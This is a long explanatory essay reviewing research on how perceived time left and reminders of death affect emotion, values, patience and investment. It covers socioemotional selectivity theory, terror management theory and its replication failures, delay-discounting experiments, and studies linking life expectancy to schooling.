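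In *Thinking About Time Influences Emotional Experience Differently in Older and Younger Adults*, Chen, Growney and Carstensen (2023) found that older people were no more focused on the present than younger people. This contradicts another assumption, that people live more in the present as their time grows short. The study asked 190 people aged 18 to 94, five times a day for a week, whether they were thinking about the past, present or future. Participants felt better when they were thinking about the present.

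Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge that several studies using the questionnaire found no link between a limited future and better well-being or a stronger positivity effect. Many other studies never measure time perspective. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands* notes that researchers who study older employees often infer a change in time horizon from differences between age groups. According to the theory, these differences come from time left rather than age, so researchers who make this inference assume what they need to show.

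### Appreciating the time that remains

In *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), Carstensen and three colleagues reply that the questionnaire measures the wrong thing, because it covers how much time people see ahead but not how much they value it. Two women of 80 who both expect about ten more years could get the same score, even if one feels that life is over and the other treats each summer as precious. Only the second has the attitude that is supposed to improve well-being.

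Carstensen's group therefore developed a questionnaire, the Appreciation of Remaining Time scale. In a study of an earlier version, *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring* (Matteson, Chu and Carstensen, 2022), older people valued their time more. The correlation with age was 0.23 among 1,384 people, so age accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who valued their time more were also happier, more satisfied with life and less depressed, and this explained part of the link between age and well-being.

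Growney, Matteson and Carstensen (2025), in *Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood*, gave the finished scale to 406 people aged 18 to 90. Older people again appreciated their time more, and people who appreciated it more felt better and had a stronger preference for emotionally meaningful partners. The scale also measured something distinct from gratitude, savouring pleasant experiences and how much time people see ahead.

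The new scale fits the data better, but partly because it changes the theory. The 1999 summary mentions only whether people see their time as open-ended or limited. If limited time helps only those who appreciate it, the theory must also explain why some people respond to a short future with appreciation and others with despair. Carstensen and her colleagues maintain that the growing value of remaining time was always part of the theory. That reading is natural, since scarce things often seem more valuable, but for two decades researchers tested the theory with a questionnaire that didn't measure how much people valued their remaining time.

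The scale also makes the prediction about happiness easier to confirm, because someone who treasures her remaining years probably enjoys her life already. Both studies apparently surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether appreciating their time makes people happier or being happy makes them appreciate it more. The scale's link with partner choice is more informative, because happiness is not an obvious reason to choose a relative over an author.

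The main claim about goals is supported by the experiments in which people's choices changed after they imagined more or less time, and by similar changes around the handover and the SARS epidemic, so it does not depend on either questionnaire. Testing the claim about happiness requires an experiment that changes how much time people see ahead and then measures both their appreciation and their well-being.

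In *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring*, Kurtz describes a small-scale experiment from 2008. About six weeks before graduation, college students wrote about their feelings towards college. Kurtz told some that they had "a very short time left" there and others "a good amount of time left." Two weeks later, the first group reported more appreciation of college life and more motivation to make the most of it, and they had become happier. But these students liked college and expected most of their lives to follow it. People who think about their own death may react differently, because no later stage of life follows it.

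## Does being reminded of death change what people value?

Terror management theory attributes much of human culture to people's knowledge that they will die. Unlike socioemotional selectivity theory, it concerns the certainty of death rather than how much time people think they have left, so it applies equally to healthy young people. It holds that people control their fear of death by believing in their culture's values and feeling that they live up to them, so a reminder of death should make them defend those values more strongly. Hundreds of published experiments reported this effect, but most of the recent attempts to repeat them have failed.

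### From Becker to terror management theory

The anthropologist Ernest Becker set out the main idea in *The Denial of Death* (1973). Humans want to stay alive, as other animals do, but they also know that they will die. Becker thought this knowledge would paralyse people if they faced it constantly. In his view, cultures protect people by giving them ways to feel their lives have lasting importance, such as serving God, raising a family or building something that will outlive them.

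In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned this idea into terror management theory. They proposed that people protect themselves with a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs about what the world is like and how to live in it. The worldview offers a kind of immortality to those who meet its standards. This can be literal, as in an afterlife, or symbolic, when something of the person survives in the world. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* gives children, relationships, achievements and group membership as examples of symbolic immortality. People also need self-esteem, which in this theory is the feeling that they meet the worldview's standards and so qualify for immortality.

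The theory might help explain why some people's time horizons extend past their own deaths. A scientist who hopes to live on through her discoveries has a reason to care about the next century. But concern for children and grandchildren can have the same effect without any fear of death.

A worldview is easier to believe when everyone nearby shares it. Someone who worships other gods or burns the flag casts doubt on it, which weakens its protection against the fear of death. Supporters of the theory therefore think this fear helps explain prejudice and even war.

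### The standard experiment

One of the first experiments, published in 1989, tested 22 municipal judges in Arizona. Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues, who included the theory's three founders, asked the judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. All the judges read the same case notes, but half had first answered two questions about their own death as part of a personality questionnaire. These judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers proposed that prostitution offended the judges' moral standards, and that thinking about death made them defend those standards more harshly. In a follow-up with students, the reminder raised bail only among those who disapproved of prostitution. With about 11 judges in each group, a few unusually severe ones could have produced much of the difference in the first experiment.

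Later experiments more often measured patriotism. Participants wrote briefly about how the thought of their own death made them feel, and about what would happen to them as they died and afterwards. Psychologists call this reminder mortality salience. A control group answered the same questions about another topic, often dental pain, which is unpleasant but rarely makes people think of dying. After a few minutes of an unrelated task, everyone rated two short essays, one praising their country and one criticising it, along with the essays' writers. If the people who wrote about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly than the control group did, researchers called the difference worldview defence.

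Researchers include the unrelated task because many have found worldview defence after a delay but not immediately. *When You Become a Superman* describes the theory's explanation, in which someone consciously thinking about death first tries to get rid of the thought, perhaps by telling herself that she is healthy and death is a long way off. After she stops thinking about death, the idea remains active outside her awareness. She can't argue with a thought she doesn't know she is having, so she protects herself symbolically, by defending her culture or raising her self-esteem. Death-related ideas should therefore come to mind more easily after a delay than immediately. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* objects that researchers added this sequence afterwards to explain why the effects appeared late.

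The evidence looked strongest in 2010, when Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments. The average effect was 0.82 standard deviations, and about 80% of the experiments used the writing task (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022, *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*). With an effect this large, the average person who spent a few minutes writing about death showed more of the predicted response than 79% of the control group.

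The theory's explanation of these experiments requires that people fear death, that the reminder activates thoughts of death, and that these thoughts change what people value. Few psychologists doubt that people fear death, since nearly everyone avoids mortal danger. But someone could fear death and think about it often without becoming more patriotic. It is also unclear whether the writing task frightens anyone. When Sætrevik and Sjåstad took physiological measurements from 101 Norwegian students, they found no sign that writing about death was more arousing than writing about toothache.

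### Does the writing task bring death to mind?

*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing about one's own death makes death-related ideas easier to call to mind. Twenty-two labs in 11 countries collected usable answers from about 3,400 students, who wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered questions about it.

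In one version of the word task, participants filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be completed as words related to death. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin." Students who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people. In the other version, participants made five words out of a jumble of letters, and the difference was 0.06 words in the same direction. The writing task seems to bring death to mind, but only slightly.

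The delay had the opposite effect of what the theory predicts. Among students who had written about death, those who read the hotel article first completed on average 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the word task. If the two groups were about the same size, these averages imply that writing about death added roughly 0.27 words immediately and only 0.07 after the delay. The thoughts of death that are supposed to influence participants in a standard experiment may have mostly faded by the time participants judge the essays.

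A 2015 meta-analysis found that death-related ideas came to mind more easily after longer delays. The newer result deserves more weight because the labs fixed their methods and main analyses before collecting data, and their results did not depend on which studies journals chose to publish. It also matches the result of the 2012 experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes, which the labs set out to repeat.

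As Rife and colleagues point out, writing about almost any topic probably makes related words easier to think of. Their result therefore doesn't show that the mind treats death in a special way. They suggest that supporters of the theory should test for worldview defence immediately, without a delay. But then the theory couldn't explain the many earlier experiments in which the effect appeared only after a delay.

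Some supporters now argue that certain defences begin immediately. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that a reminder of a crisis immediately made people conform more to others, and interprets this as an early defence against death. This may be right, but if defences can appear either immediately or after a delay, the timing of an effect can no longer count against the theory.

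### Attempts to repeat the main result

Large tests have given weaker support to the claim that thoughts of death change people's values. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 American labs tested 2,220 people in a repeat of a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. In the original, Americans who wrote about death preferred a pro-American essay writer to an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. *Many Labs 4* did not find this effect.

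The project's main purpose was to test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. About half of the labs designed their own version from the published description, and the others followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with several of the original researchers. Neither group reproduced the result. In the final report, published in 2022, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the average that Burke and colleagues had reported.

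Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, defended the theory by arguing that the project's published plan required at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per lab, and that several labs had recruited fewer. When they left out those labs, they found a significant effect. The original researchers had also advised that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who identified strongly with American culture. People who don't care about the United States have little reason to defend it when they think about death.

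In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sets of rules and under their own, which kept every lab. The last column of the table shows how many times better the data fit a model with no effect than a model with a single positive effect shared by all labs. A number below 1 means the model with the effect fits better.

| Rules for including data | People | Labs | Estimated effect (95% range) | Support for no effect |
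|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, all participants | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.35 |
| Chatard and colleagues, all participants | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.16 |
| Chatard and colleagues, white and US-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
| Chatard and colleagues, also strongly American in identity | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, all participants | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.33 |
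| Hoogeveen and colleagues, white, US-born and strongly American in identity | 272 | 9 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.77 |

The estimates rise when Chatard and colleagues' rules become stricter, as the theory's defenders would expect. But the strictest version keeps only about a tenth of the participants, and its margin of error includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Of the 45 combinations of rules that Hoogeveen and colleagues tried, only two favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, which is very weak evidence.

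Chatard and colleagues were right to object if the organisers departed from their plan, because researchers who can change the rules after seeing the data can often get the result they want. But leaving out small labs is not otherwise a good way to find the effect, because the analysis already gives less weight to the less precise estimates that small samples produce.

The project's timing may matter more. In a summary of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report that at least one of the original researchers would not have run the study when the project did, from September 2016 to May 2017. Donald Trump won the presidential election during that period, and an essay criticising the United States may have fitted some students' values better than one praising it. This could hide the effect in an experiment on American patriotism, but it cannot explain failures to find it in other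 countries or with other values.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad had Norwegian students read essays about Norway and essays for and against protecting democratic rights after a terrorist attack. They included the second topic because many earlier experiments had used patriotism or hostility to outsiders, which people might show in response to any threat, and they wanted a value less related to conflict between groups. Writing about death did not affect how the students judged either set of essays. A second experiment, with 784 Americans, also found no effect on patriotism or on how participants would share a lottery prize.

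Other researchers have had similar results. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made people prefer an essay on how humans differ from animals. They found no effect in 128 volunteers. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, failed to reproduce the standard result in five studies. *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* aimed to correct the weaknesses of earlier replications, but Rife and colleagues count it among the failures.

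*No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias* (Otsubo and Yamaguchi, 2023) tested how quickly 895 adults in Japan associated Japanese and Korean surnames with good or bad things. Thinking about death made no difference. Otsubo and Yamaguchi take this as evidence that East Asians don't respond to death by defending their worldview. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (2026) also holds that responses depend on culture, self-esteem and other traits. Such differences are plausible, but the theory is supposed to describe a basic human response to death. If researchers add an exception each time an experiment fails, the theory will become impossible to test.

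### How reliable are the published experiments?

Hundreds of successful experiments can give a misleading picture if journals publish few failures. According to *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, the average experiment had about 28 people in each group. With groups of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.54 standard deviations. So if the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations and journals published only significant results, every published estimate in the predicted direction would be more than twice the true effect. Averaging those estimates, as Burke and colleagues did, would not remove the error.

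Burke, with Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, later examined experiments on whether people who think about death follow whichever social norm is on their minds at the time (*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, 2022). The published average for this combined effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were no longer distinguishable from zero.

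The largest review, *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), reached a less definite conclusion. It applied several correction methods to between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Some methods indicated a real average effect, while another gave a slightly negative estimate. The methods make different assumptions about which results go unpublished and how much the true effect varies between experiments. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that some studies probably measured real effects, but that most studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious.

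They advised researchers who repeat these experiments to follow expert guidance closely and to expect a correlation of only 0.18 between the reminder and the response. That equals a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, less than half of the 2010 estimate. An experiment with 28 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting it, compared with about 95% for the 200 per group that the review recommends.

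Schimmack draws a stronger conclusion from the same data using z-curve, a method that looks at how far published results lie above the threshold for statistical significance. Most of the results here are just above it, as they would be if researchers had run many weak studies and published only those that happened to reach significance. If most studies had had a good chance of detecting a real effect, many results would be far above the threshold.

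Z-curve uses this pattern to estimate what share of all the studies ever run, including unpublished ones, would have been significant. The estimate is 8%, with a margin of error from 5% to 17%. Even if thoughts of death had no effect, 5% of studies would be significant by chance. Soto and Schimmack therefore argue in *An Average Power Primer* that the estimate cannot rule out that all of the more than 800 significant results are false positives.

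This possibility is hard to believe if taken literally. To get 825 significant results by chance alone, at a rate of 5%, researchers would have had to run about 16,500 experiments and leave more than 15,000 unpublished. They would have needed far fewer experiments if they had tried several analyses on each data set and reported the one that gave a significant result. Soto and Schimmack acknowledge that such practices would change the calculation.

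In the same paper, Soto and Schimmack also estimate that if researchers repeated their published experiments exactly, with new participants, about 19% would be significant again, with a margin of error from 12% to 26%. They accept that, given this estimate, the results cannot all be false positives. But roughly four in five would fail, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Only 15 results are too strong to be plausibly explained by chance. These are the best candidates for replication, although Schimmack warns that errors or fraud can also produce very strong results.

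Chen, Benjamin and colleagues' advice may be too optimistic. In Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack reports that they mistook one kind of test statistic for another when calculating effect sizes, which made many effects look much larger than they were. One of their correction methods gave an average of 0.36 standard deviations, almost exactly the effect they tell researchers to expect. When Schimmack recalculated the effects, he got averages of 0.12 to 0.17. If the true effect is about 0.15, researchers would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect that small would be compatible with the main result of Many Labs 4.

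### What a short reminder can test

The replications may have failed because the reminder of death was too weak, rather than because the theory is wrong. *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, a comment on Rife and colleagues' study, argues that people may defend their values only when thoughts of death become strong enough. The writing task might bring death slightly closer to mind without triggering that defence. Among students who wrote about death and went straight to the jumbled-letters task, fewer than a quarter produced even one death-related word.

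This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it undermines most of the theory's evidence. If the writing task is too weak to change people's values, it should also have been too weak in the hundreds of experiments that reported large effects. According to the comment, participants in recent online studies may have engaged less with the task, or the pandemic may have made thoughts of death more familiar. Neither explains the failed replication in Many Labs 4, which finished collecting data in 2017. A real epidemic is a stronger reminder than a writing task, though it also changes people's lives in many other ways.

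Even a perfect experiment of this kind would test only part of Becker's idea. The control group, who write about dental pain, have also known since childhood that they will die. If this knowledge has already shaped people's religion, ambitions and loyalties, it has affected both groups equally, and a few more minutes of thinking about death may add nothing. So the replications are good evidence that brief reminders of death have little effect on people's values, but they don't show that a lifetime of knowing about death has little effect.

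To test the larger claim directly, researchers would need to compare people who know they will die with similar people who don't. Young children come closest to the second group, because they take several years to understand that death is permanent and happens to everyone. But they also learn their culture's values during those years, so it would be hard to tell whether a child had become attached to those values because of learning about death.

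## Do reminders of death make people more impatient?

A reminder of death might change how patient people are, even if it doesn't make them defend their culture's values. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to think about death and then choose between money now and more money later. The first experiments reported clear effects, but some found that people became more patient and others found that they became less patient. Most attempts to repeat these experiments found no effect.

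### Two opposite predictions

Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, give reasons why reminders of death could make people either more or less impatient. Someone who remembers that she could die has a reason to take what she can get now, and the Roman poet Horace advised people to seize the day and trust tomorrow as little as possible. Human ancestors lived in constant danger, so natural selection may also have favoured people who took immediate rewards when death was on their minds.

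The opposite prediction, that reminders of death make people more patient, comes partly from terror management theory. If people want something of themselves to outlast death, a reminder of death should make the future matter more to them. The prediction also draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant or unlikely things. A guest might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it she thinks about what to wear. Death seems far away to most students, so thinking about it might put them in an abstract frame of mind, which earlier experiments had linked to better self-control.

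Based on survival odds alone, reminders of death should have almost no effect on impatience. A young adult's risk of dying within three months takes only about a cent off the value of $50 due then, and writing about death doesn't change that risk.

The wish to outlast death is also a poor reason to wait three months for a payment, since the money will probably be spent long before the person dies. Kelley and Schmeichel cite a 2012 study by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues that used a choice better suited to this wish. People reminded of death gave more to a charity that would help the needy in the future than to one that would help them now.

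### Writing about death before choosing

Thinking about death seemed to make people less impatient in an experiment by Kelley and Schmeichel. They asked 118 students in Texas to write about either their own death or a painful dental procedure. The students then made hypothetical choices between $50 now and a sum in three months, which rose from $50 to $100 in steps of $5. On average, those who had written about death would wait for $66.67, while the others wanted $72.84. Both groups were still very impatient, with discount rates of about 115% and 150% a year.

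The experiment had no neutral control group, so the difference between the groups may have arisen because writing about dental pain made people less patient, rather than because writing about death made them more patient. Kelley and Schmeichel acknowledge this and mention a study in which people in pain were more likely to choose a dessert over a reward such as a pen.

*The effect of COVID-19-induced mortality salience on delay discounting* (Sonmez, 2021) found the reverse, with reminders of death making people more impatient. In the summer of 2020, half of 167 students in Turkey read about COVID-19 deaths and wrote about their own death, while the other half read and wrote about film awards. The first group wanted 342.35 lira to wait three months instead of taking 200 lira immediately, compared with 319.27 lira for the second group. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). The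 text about the pandemic may also have reminded students that the economy was in trouble, which is itself a good reason to want money early.

Sonmez suggested that construal level theory could explain both results. Death felt close during the pandemic, so thinking about it may have made students think concretely and focus on the present. But the theory did badly in a large test, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), in which 78 labs tested 11,775 people on four kinds of distance. Distance in time changed abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The labs did not study death or patience, but if distance in time hardly changes how abstractly people think, it is unlikely to explain why students in Texas and Turkey responded differently to thoughts of death.

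The closest repeat of the Texas experiment found no significant effect. In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould (2022) preregistered their study and gave the same choices to 189 people online. They required everyone to write at least 300 characters so that nobody could skip the writing task. The people who wrote about death were slightly but not significantly more impatient (p = 0.088), and a second, standard questionnaire showed almost no difference. Tunney and Raybould also found an error in the discount rates that Kelley and Schmeichel had reported, but correcting it made the original effect slightly larger.

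Weighting the three experiments by size gives an average effect toward impatience of less than 0.1 standard deviations. The margin of error is about 0.18 either way, so the true average effect could easily be zero.

### Does a poor childhood change the response?

Reminders of death could make some people more impatient and others less, in which case an average effect near zero would be misleading. Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2011) reported in *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards* that the effect depends on how wealthy a person's childhood was. They drew on life history theory, which links danger to a preference for early rewards.

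In the first experiment, 97 students read either a fake *New York Times* story called "Dangerous Times Ahead," about rising violence and death in the United States, or an article about a man looking for his lost keys. They then chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $1,000. After reading about violence, students who had grown up relatively poor took more risks, while those who had grown up relatively wealthy took slightly fewer, though this decrease was not significant.

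In the second experiment, 71 students also chose between $100 tomorrow and a larger amount, from $110 to $170, in 90 days. After reading the violent story, students who grew up poorer seemed to become less patient and more willing to gamble, while those who grew up wealthier seemed to become more patient and less willing to gamble. A third experiment, with 44 students, found a similar pattern for patience.

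The evidence on patience was weaker than the evidence on risk. Griskevicius and colleagues used a statistical test that makes it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. In the second experiment, this test gave a p-value of 0.048 for the link between childhood wealth and the story's effect on patience, while an ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.08. By the two-sided test, the increase in impatience among students who grew up poorer was not significant in either experiment (p of about 0.11 and 0.15). The clearest change in patience was in the third experiment, where students from wealthier families became *more* patient.

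Life history theory doesn't obviously predict this split. Griskevicius and colleagues expected it because they had seen a similar one in earlier experiments on how soon people wanted children, but they wrote that the reasons were unclear. People who grew up with money may expect to be able to protect themselves from danger and so still think planning ahead is worthwhile.

Other researchers have mostly failed to find this difference by childhood wealth. Pepper, Corby and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, repeated the second experiment three times in Britain, with 72, 159 and 162 people. Childhood wealth made no significant difference to how the story affected risk-taking or patience in any of the experiments, or in all three combined. They had rewritten the story for British readers, replacing shootings with stabbings,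 and a pilot test suggested that their version made the future seem less uncertain than the original. This might have weakened the effect. But in the third experiment, how convincing people found the story did not predict their choices.

In *Does the thought of death accelerate a fast life history strategy?*, Frederick, Khan and Ancona (2016) found no significant difference in patience among 85 students in the United States. In a master's thesis, *Examining the Interactive Effects of Time Perspective and Life History on Decision-making*, Robins (2026) also tested college students and found that neither the reminder of death nor childhood experience was related to their choices.

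The largest replication, by Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker, tested more than 1,000 American adults. People from poorer childhoods took slightly more risks after reading about violence, but the researchers found no such effect on patience. Childhood poverty explained less than 1% of the differences in risk-taking, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making?* (2025). In *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*, Dolan (2025) puts the gap between people from poorer and wealthier childhoods at less than one extra risky choice out of seven.

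Gladstone's participants were about 40 on average, twice the age of the original students. The younger participants, analysed separately, showed a slight tendency towards the original result for patience. Age could therefore explain the failure to find the effect, but the explanation is weak because Robins, Frederick, Khan and Ancona, and Pepper and colleagues in their first experiment all tested students and did not find it either.

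### Saving money as a comfort

Reminders of death may also affect how much people want to save. Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir (2013), in *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety*, proposed that savings protect people from the fear of death by giving them a sense of control over the future. They asked 120 Polish adults to imagine either good weather, spending a windfall on luxuries, or saving the windfall, and then to answer 12 questions about fear of death. People who had imagined good weather gave 7.1 fearful answers on average, compared with 5.8 for spending and 4.6 for saving.

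In two later experiments, people thought about death or dental pain, solved a crossword, and then divided an imaginary windfall between saving and spending. In a Polish sample, those who had thought about death put 64% into savings, compared with 48% for those who had thought about dental pain. In an American sample, the figures were 76% and 66%.

These results don't necessarily mean that people became more patient. The researchers counted money kept within immediate reach as savings, and someone worried about emergencies may want such a reserve even if she discounts the future steeply. The experiments were also small, with 88 and 81 people, and used no real money. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about death may make saving more appealing but harder to do, since other studies suggest that such thoughts weaken self-control.

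Reminders of death have also seemed to encourage spending. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues describe a study in which people who thought about death expected to spend more on clothes and entertainment in the future. In their own study, people reminded of death demanded more compensation for giving up an immediate payment. The team interpreted this apparent impatience as a sign that participants had come to value money more as a comfort.

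### Theories that fit either result

Terror management theory can explain opposite responses to a reminder of death: saving or spending, and waiting or refusing to wait. Its supporters could say that people save to feel secure and spend to raise their self-esteem. Kelley and Schmeichel cite studies that found more risky driving, gambling and sunbathing after reminders of death among people whose self-esteem depended on such behaviour.

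A theory can reasonably predict different effects in different conditions if it specifies the conditions in advance. Kelley and Schmeichel made a prediction of this kind. They had measured patience immediately after the writing task, and suspected that people would favour the present after a delay. In the windfall experiments, people spent a delay solving the crossword and still chose to save more. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although choosing to save is not the same as being patient.

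Life history theory can also explain either result. Tunney and Raybould point out that if people who grew up poor prefer immediate rewards, a supporter can say they learned from scarcity to take what they could get, and if they prefer to wait, that they learned to hoard.

This flexibility is a problem because a theory that says a reminder of death is equally likely to make people more or less patient can't be tested by the direction of the effect. If reminders do nothing, any difference between the groups is due to chance and is also equally likely to go either way, so finding that the death group was more patient wouldn't favour either explanation. Only the size of the difference could favour the theory, and the largest replication found no effect on patience.

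Researchers could test the theory better by randomly assigning people to choose immediately or after a delay, and by registering beforehand which group they expect to become less patient. A matching result would support the theory much more than an explanation devised after the experiment.

### What a few minutes of writing can test

The writing task cannot test whether a short life gives people a reason to be impatient, however well the experiment is run. A student who writes about her death learns nothing new about when she will die, so she has no reason to change her estimate of her chance of living to collect a later payment, or her choices based on it. A news story about violence might raise her estimate of the danger, but the effect on her choices should be tiny. If the story convinced her that her yearly risk of dying had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, $100 in 90 days would be worth about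 2.5 cents less to her. Griskevicius and colleagues changed the delayed payment in steps of $10, which are far too large to detect a difference of a few cents.

The writing task can test whether having death in mind at the moment of choice affects what people choose. It cannot show the effect of a lifetime of knowing about death, because the control group has the same knowledge. The same limit applies to research on worldview defence.

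Imagining one's own death in detail may have a stronger effect than writing about it once. In *Neural Representations of Death in the Cortical Midline Structures Promote Temporal Discounting* (2021), Yanagisawa, Kashima and colleagues asked 30 young adults in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between 4,000 yen now and a larger sum up to a year later. Before each choice, participants imagined a scene. Some scenes involved death, such as a diagnosis of terminal cancer, while others were about equally unpleasant, such as losing a job. On a scale from 0 (always taking the immediate money) to 1 (always waiting), patience averaged 0.57 after scenes of death and 0.68 after the other unpleasant scenes.

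Imagining unpleasant scenes does not generally seem to make people impatient. In another of Tunney and Raybould's experiments, 300 people imagined events before each choice, and those who imagined misfortunes such as food poisoning or a traffic accident were more patient than those who imagined using a pencil or opening a cabinet. The scenes of death may have had a different effect because they changed how long people imagined they had left. Someone who has just pictured herself with terminal cancer has good reason not to wait a year for money. If participants answered as though the scene were real, they were responding to a shorter life expectancy rather than to a reminder that everyone dies eventually.

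## Do people who expect longer lives invest more in the future?

Reminders of death in the laboratory don't change how long people can expect to live, so to learn how a longer life affects behaviour, researchers have studied people whose chances of survival differ, such as carriers of a fatal gene or villagers who gained access to HIV treatment. People who can expect to live longer generally invest more in schooling and savings. It is less clear that they are more patient, because a longer life makes some investments worthwhile even if a person's patience stays the same.

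### A longer payoff period or greater patience?

Suppose a course costs 1 unit and raises a woman's income by 0.1 units a year for the rest of her life. If she doesn't discount the future, the course pays for itself after ten years. With eight years left to live, she would lose 0.2 units by taking it, and with 40 years left she would gain 3 units. If a medical treatment gave her those extra years, she would have a good reason to enrol, even though she would value next year's income the same as before.

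Greater patience can have the same effect. If she discounts at a rate r and has T years left, the extra income is worth

0.1·(1 − exp(−rT))/r

The table shows what she gains or loses after paying for the course.

| Years left | No discounting | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

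We can't tell from a rise in enrolment alone whether people expect to live longer or have become more patient. A woman with a 5% discount rate and ten years left would turn the course down, but would take it if she gained another ten years. If she had 20 years left and a 10% rate, she would take it only if her rate fell far enough, for example to 5%. At 10% the course never makes a profit, however long she lives, so extra years matter less to impatient people.

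An intertemporal choice task can help separate the two explanations. A woman's choice between $100 now and $120 in a year should hardly depend on whether she has 20 years left or 40, because she will almost certainly be alive next year either way. Studies of schooling and saving measure investment, and only studies that use choices like this one measure time preference.

### Safer childbirth and girls' schooling

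Maternal deaths in Sri Lanka fell from 18 per 1,000 births in 1946 to 5 in 1953, as the country gained more clinics, free ambulances and new drugs such as penicillin. Women had about five children each, so a girl's risk of eventually dying in childbirth fell from roughly 9% to 2.5%.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, used this change to test whether girls get more schooling when they can expect to live longer. They compared girls with boys, before and after the change, in districts where maternal deaths had fallen a lot and districts where they had fallen less. Boys make a good comparison because they lived in the same districts but could not die in childbirth. The timing of maternal deaths also suits the test, because childbirth kills women after they have left school but early in their working lives. Preventing those deaths therefore adds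 many years in which women can benefit from their education. A fall in infant deaths would not have this effect, since children who reach school age have already survived infancy.

Safer childbirth added 1.5 years to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. Girls' schooling rose by 0.17 years, and their literacy rose by one percentage point. Each extra year of life expectancy was therefore associated with about 0.11 more years of school.

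Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's evidence is about investment. In their theoretical model, the household's discount rate does not change, and parents give a daughter more schooling only because she is more likely to live long enough to benefit from it.

The main threat to this conclusion is that something else may have encouraged girls in particular to stay in school in the same districts. For example, the government employed more midwives during this period, and the prospect of such a job could have made schooling more attractive to girls however long they expected to live. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found suggestive evidence that other health improvements affected boys and girls alike. They also checked whether girls did better because fewer had lost their mothers, but the fall in orphanhood was much too small to explain the result. They had no data on what parents believed about their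 daughters' chances of survival, though a family would probably notice that fewer women nearby were dying in childbirth.

### People who carry the Huntington's mutation

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys brain cells, usually from middle age, and shortens life by decades. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, which makes inheritance within these families close to a randomised experiment.

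*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had the same initial risk of carrying the Huntington's disease mutation but differed in whether they carried it. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10% lower attendance. In Sri Lanka, the corresponding elasticities were 0.6 for literacy and 1.0 for years of schooling.

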